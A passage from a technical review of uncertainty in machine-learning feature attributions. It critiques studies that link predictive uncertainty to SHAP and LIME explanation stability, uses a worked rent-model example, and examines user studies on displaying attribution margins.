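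Their most informative test used random forests on three datasets about wine, dry beans and rice. They sorted the test cases into three groups by model uncertainty, took 50 from each, and compared the SHAP rankings before and after adding noise to the inputs. At every noise level, the rankings agreed best in the low-uncertainty group, slightly less in the middle group and much less in the high-uncertainty group.

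They also report strong negative correlations between uncertainty and stability for many models and explainers, but these are weaker evidence. Each correlation compares averages across a few noise levels. For photographs of tomato leaves, average uncertainty rose and average stability fell across all seven noise levels, which gives a rank correlation of exactly −1. Any quantity that rises steadily with the noise would give the same correlation, even if it couldn't be used to tell which photographs have unstable explanations.

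To measure the practical benefit, Mikriukov and colleagues pooled ten noise levels and called an explanation stable if its rank correlation with the noise-free explanation was at least 0.7. Their precision and recall figures also determine the share of stable explanations among the rejected cases:

| Dataset | All cases | More certain half | Rejected half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 74% | 55% |
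| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 75% |

On the bean and rice data, almost every explanation that passed the filter was stable, but so were most of those it rejected. The filter worked poorly on the wine data, where uncertainty varied little between cases. For a neural network explained with LIME on that dataset, keeping only the most certain 30 percent even lowered the average rank correlation, from 0.747 to 0.722.

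Some of the success may have little to do with limited training data. The trees in the forest were up to 15 levels deep, and the leaves of such trees often contain a single class. A tree then outputs a probability near 0 or 1, and the variance across trees is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the forest's predicted probability. This variance is largest at $p = 0.5$, so the measure partly reflects how close a case is to the decision boundary. If the classes overlap there, more data will not remove the variance.

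Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied this overlap in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*. On ten small datasets, they estimated aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to noise in the outcome itself, in three ways and correlated it with the instability of SHAP explanations, using the same measure of stability as Slack and colleagues. Most correlations were positive but modest. With a nearest-neighbour estimate, they ranged from 0.68 on the iris data to −0.31 on the wine data.

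Zhu and colleagues then discarded the 30 percent of cases with the highest model uncertainty. The nearest-neighbour correlation rose to 0.52 for wine and did not fall on any of the other nine datasets. With the random forest estimate, however, discarding cases weakened the correlation on five of the ten datasets, and on iris it fell from 0.56 to 0.17. The result depends heavily on the method used to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

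They recommend rejecting explanations when model uncertainty is high, but they give little evidence for this. Their rejection curves only show how many explanations each threshold removes. To show that the rejected explanations are worse, they present the most uncertain case from a glass dataset and the most uncertain MNIST image. The glass sample is clearly an outlier on the two features that SHAP ranks highest, but two extreme cases don't show where to set a threshold.

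Neither study computed an attribution band, and predictive uncertainty is not a reliable substitute for one. In the marginal game for the rent model, every attribution has a margin of ± 98 euros, both for the flat with above-average area and rooms and for a flat whose area is one standard deviation above average but whose number of rooms is one standard deviation below. The prediction has a margin of ± 62 euros for the first flat, where the errors in the two coefficients cancel, and ± 186 euros for the second, where they add up. A filter on predictive uncertainty could keep the first explanation and reject the second, although their attributions are equally uncertain.

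### Why stable or narrow does not mean correct

An explanation can be unstable even when the model is fully known, because the features may be measured with error. In the rent example, let the coefficients be exactly 200 and 100 euros and the measurement error 0.1 standard deviations for each feature. For the flat one standard deviation above average in both features, area practically always stays ahead of rooms. For a flat only 0.1 standard deviations above average in both, the true attributions are 20 and 10 euros, and the error reverses their order more than a quarter of the time. The second flat's ranking is less stable because its attributions are small relative to the error.

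The same problem affects a test that Mikriukov and colleagues use to show that explanations of more certain predictions are also more faithful to the model. They replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with their median values and found that the log-odds moved much further for predictions with low uncertainty. In the rent model, setting area to its average changes the prediction by 200 euros for one flat and 20 for the other, and both changes match the attributions exactly. The size of the change measures how large the effect is, so a test of faithfulness would have to compare it with the change that the attribution implies.

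Conversely, a stable explanation can be wrong. In the simulations with two nearly identical features, the refitted models agreed closely, but their intervals still missed the true attribution about half the time. Where the true function has a jump, a correct attribution must change abruptly, and a method that smooths out the change will look more stable.

Narrow bands have the same weakness, since halving every width makes any method look more precise. So EAGLE's shorter intervals are not evidence of better coverage. GPEC's wide bands near complicated boundaries also don't show that the explanations there are wrong.

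A stricter check on real data is to split the dataset at random into two halves, train a model on each, and see whether their attributions differ by more than the bands allow. For the rent model, 44 flats give the area coefficient a standard error of 50 euros, so each half of 22 flats gives about 71 euros. The errors of the two least-squares fits are independent, so their difference has a standard deviation of 100 euros. If the two attributions for area regularly differ by more than 196 euros, the bands are too narrow.

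Agreement between the halves would prove much less, because a shared prior, kernel or shrinkage can bias both fits in the same direction. So the check can show that the bands are too narrow, but not that they are wide enough.

### What people do with the bands

Chau and colleagues say that a longer bar for an uncertain feature lets users calibrate their trust in the explanation, and Marx and colleagues make a similar claim for their sets. Neither paper tests this with users.

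Slack and colleagues ran a user study with 31 people who had a background in computer science, but did not show them any intervals. For each of 15 images of digits, the researchers generated explanations with different numbers of perturbations and chose one, using the model's own measure of error uncertainty for BayesLIME and the quality of the linear fit for LIME. They then hid the most important parts of the image, according to the explanation, and asked participants to guess the digit. Participants made more errors with BayesLIME (30.7 percent) than with LIME (25.7 percent), which suggests that BayesLIME had found more informative parts.

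The reported standard error of 0.3 percentage points cannot be right. If it were, the difference would be about 12 standard errors, and the p-value would be far smaller than the reported 0.028. That p-value implies a standard error of about 2.6 points for the difference, so the evidence is moderate. The study shows at most that error uncertainty helps to select an explanation. Slack and colleagues leave the calibration of users' trust to future work.

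Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested a display of attribution uncertainty with users. Participants played quality inspectors who were to accept a wine if they thought its score was above 50, and reject it otherwise. A system helped them by predicting the score, from 0 to 100, from five chemical measurements. Two of the measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, had a known error, and the researchers simulated how this error affects the attributions from LIME. The uncertainty bands in the display therefore reflect uncertainty in the input, with the model held fixed.

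Each participant worked with two of five displays and judged 15 wines with each. One display had no explanation and another had ordinary attributions. A third added a margin such as ± 1.0 to each attribution, meant to contain the value with 90 percent probability. The other two used "suppressed" attributions, one with margins and one without. Suppression adds a penalty to LIME for relying on uncertain measurements, which shifts some of the attribution to other features. In one example, the attribution for alcohol fell from 2.5 to 1.3.

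Of 270 workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk, 147 passed a screening quiz and completed the study, and the analysis includes 131. Adding margins to ordinary attributions increased the time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. Participants made 12.0 correct decisions out of 15 with margins and 12.6 without, a difference that was not significant. Margins did not improve trust, confidence or perceived helpfulness.

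Participants did better with suppressed attributions, making about 13.9 correct decisions. They also trusted the system more, even though the suppressed explanation is less faithful to how the model uses alcohol at the measured value. Trust may therefore be a poor measure of an explanation's quality. The display also changed the predicted score and gave it a smaller margin, so the attributions may not explain the improvement.

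The design favours any display that makes people follow the system. Wang and colleagues chose only wines for which the system's score was on the correct side of 50, although they told participants that it could be wrong. Anyone who always agreed with the system would have made all 15 decisions correctly, so a margin that led someone to doubt the system could only do harm. The researchers say they did not test whether trust was appropriate. The study is reasonable evidence that margins slow people down and don't automatically increase trust, but it cannot show whether good margins help people notice a bad explanation.

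Before the main study, the researchers interviewed 12 people from a university about the displays. Several said that the margins helped them understand where the uncertainty of the score came from. Others used them in ways that no improvement in coverage would correct:

- One participant became less certain of the score after seeing the margins on the attributions, although they only broke down an uncertainty that the display already included.
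- Another thought that a low vinegar reading should raise the score, but its attribution was −0.1. She used the margin of ± 1.0 to raise her own estimate by a full point.
- Two participants considered only the worst case, while a third used the upper end of the range to justify accepting a borderline wine.

One interviewee noticed that the margins did not add up to the margin of the total score. The researchers explained that the squares of the margins add up instead. That rule works when the errors are independent, as they were for the two measurements. For the flat with above-average area and rooms, the rule would combine two margins of ± 98 euros into ± 139 euros for the sum, more than twice the correct ± 62 euros. Even a reader who knows the rule would therefore misjudge the total from a plot with separate bars.

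When participants saw margins on ordinary attributions, those with a higher tolerance for uncertainty, as measured by a short questionnaire, set their own scores about 2.1 points from the system's, while less tolerant participants were 3.6 points away. This exploratory analysis suggests that the effect of margins depends partly on the reader's temperament.

A test of whether bands help users calibrate their trust would need a system that is sometimes wrong and whose attributions are less accurate where the bands are wide. If the bands help, participants should rely on the system less in cases with wide bands and just as much in the others. A second group could see the same bands shuffled between cases. If both groups made equally good decisions, the band widths would not have helped participants decide.
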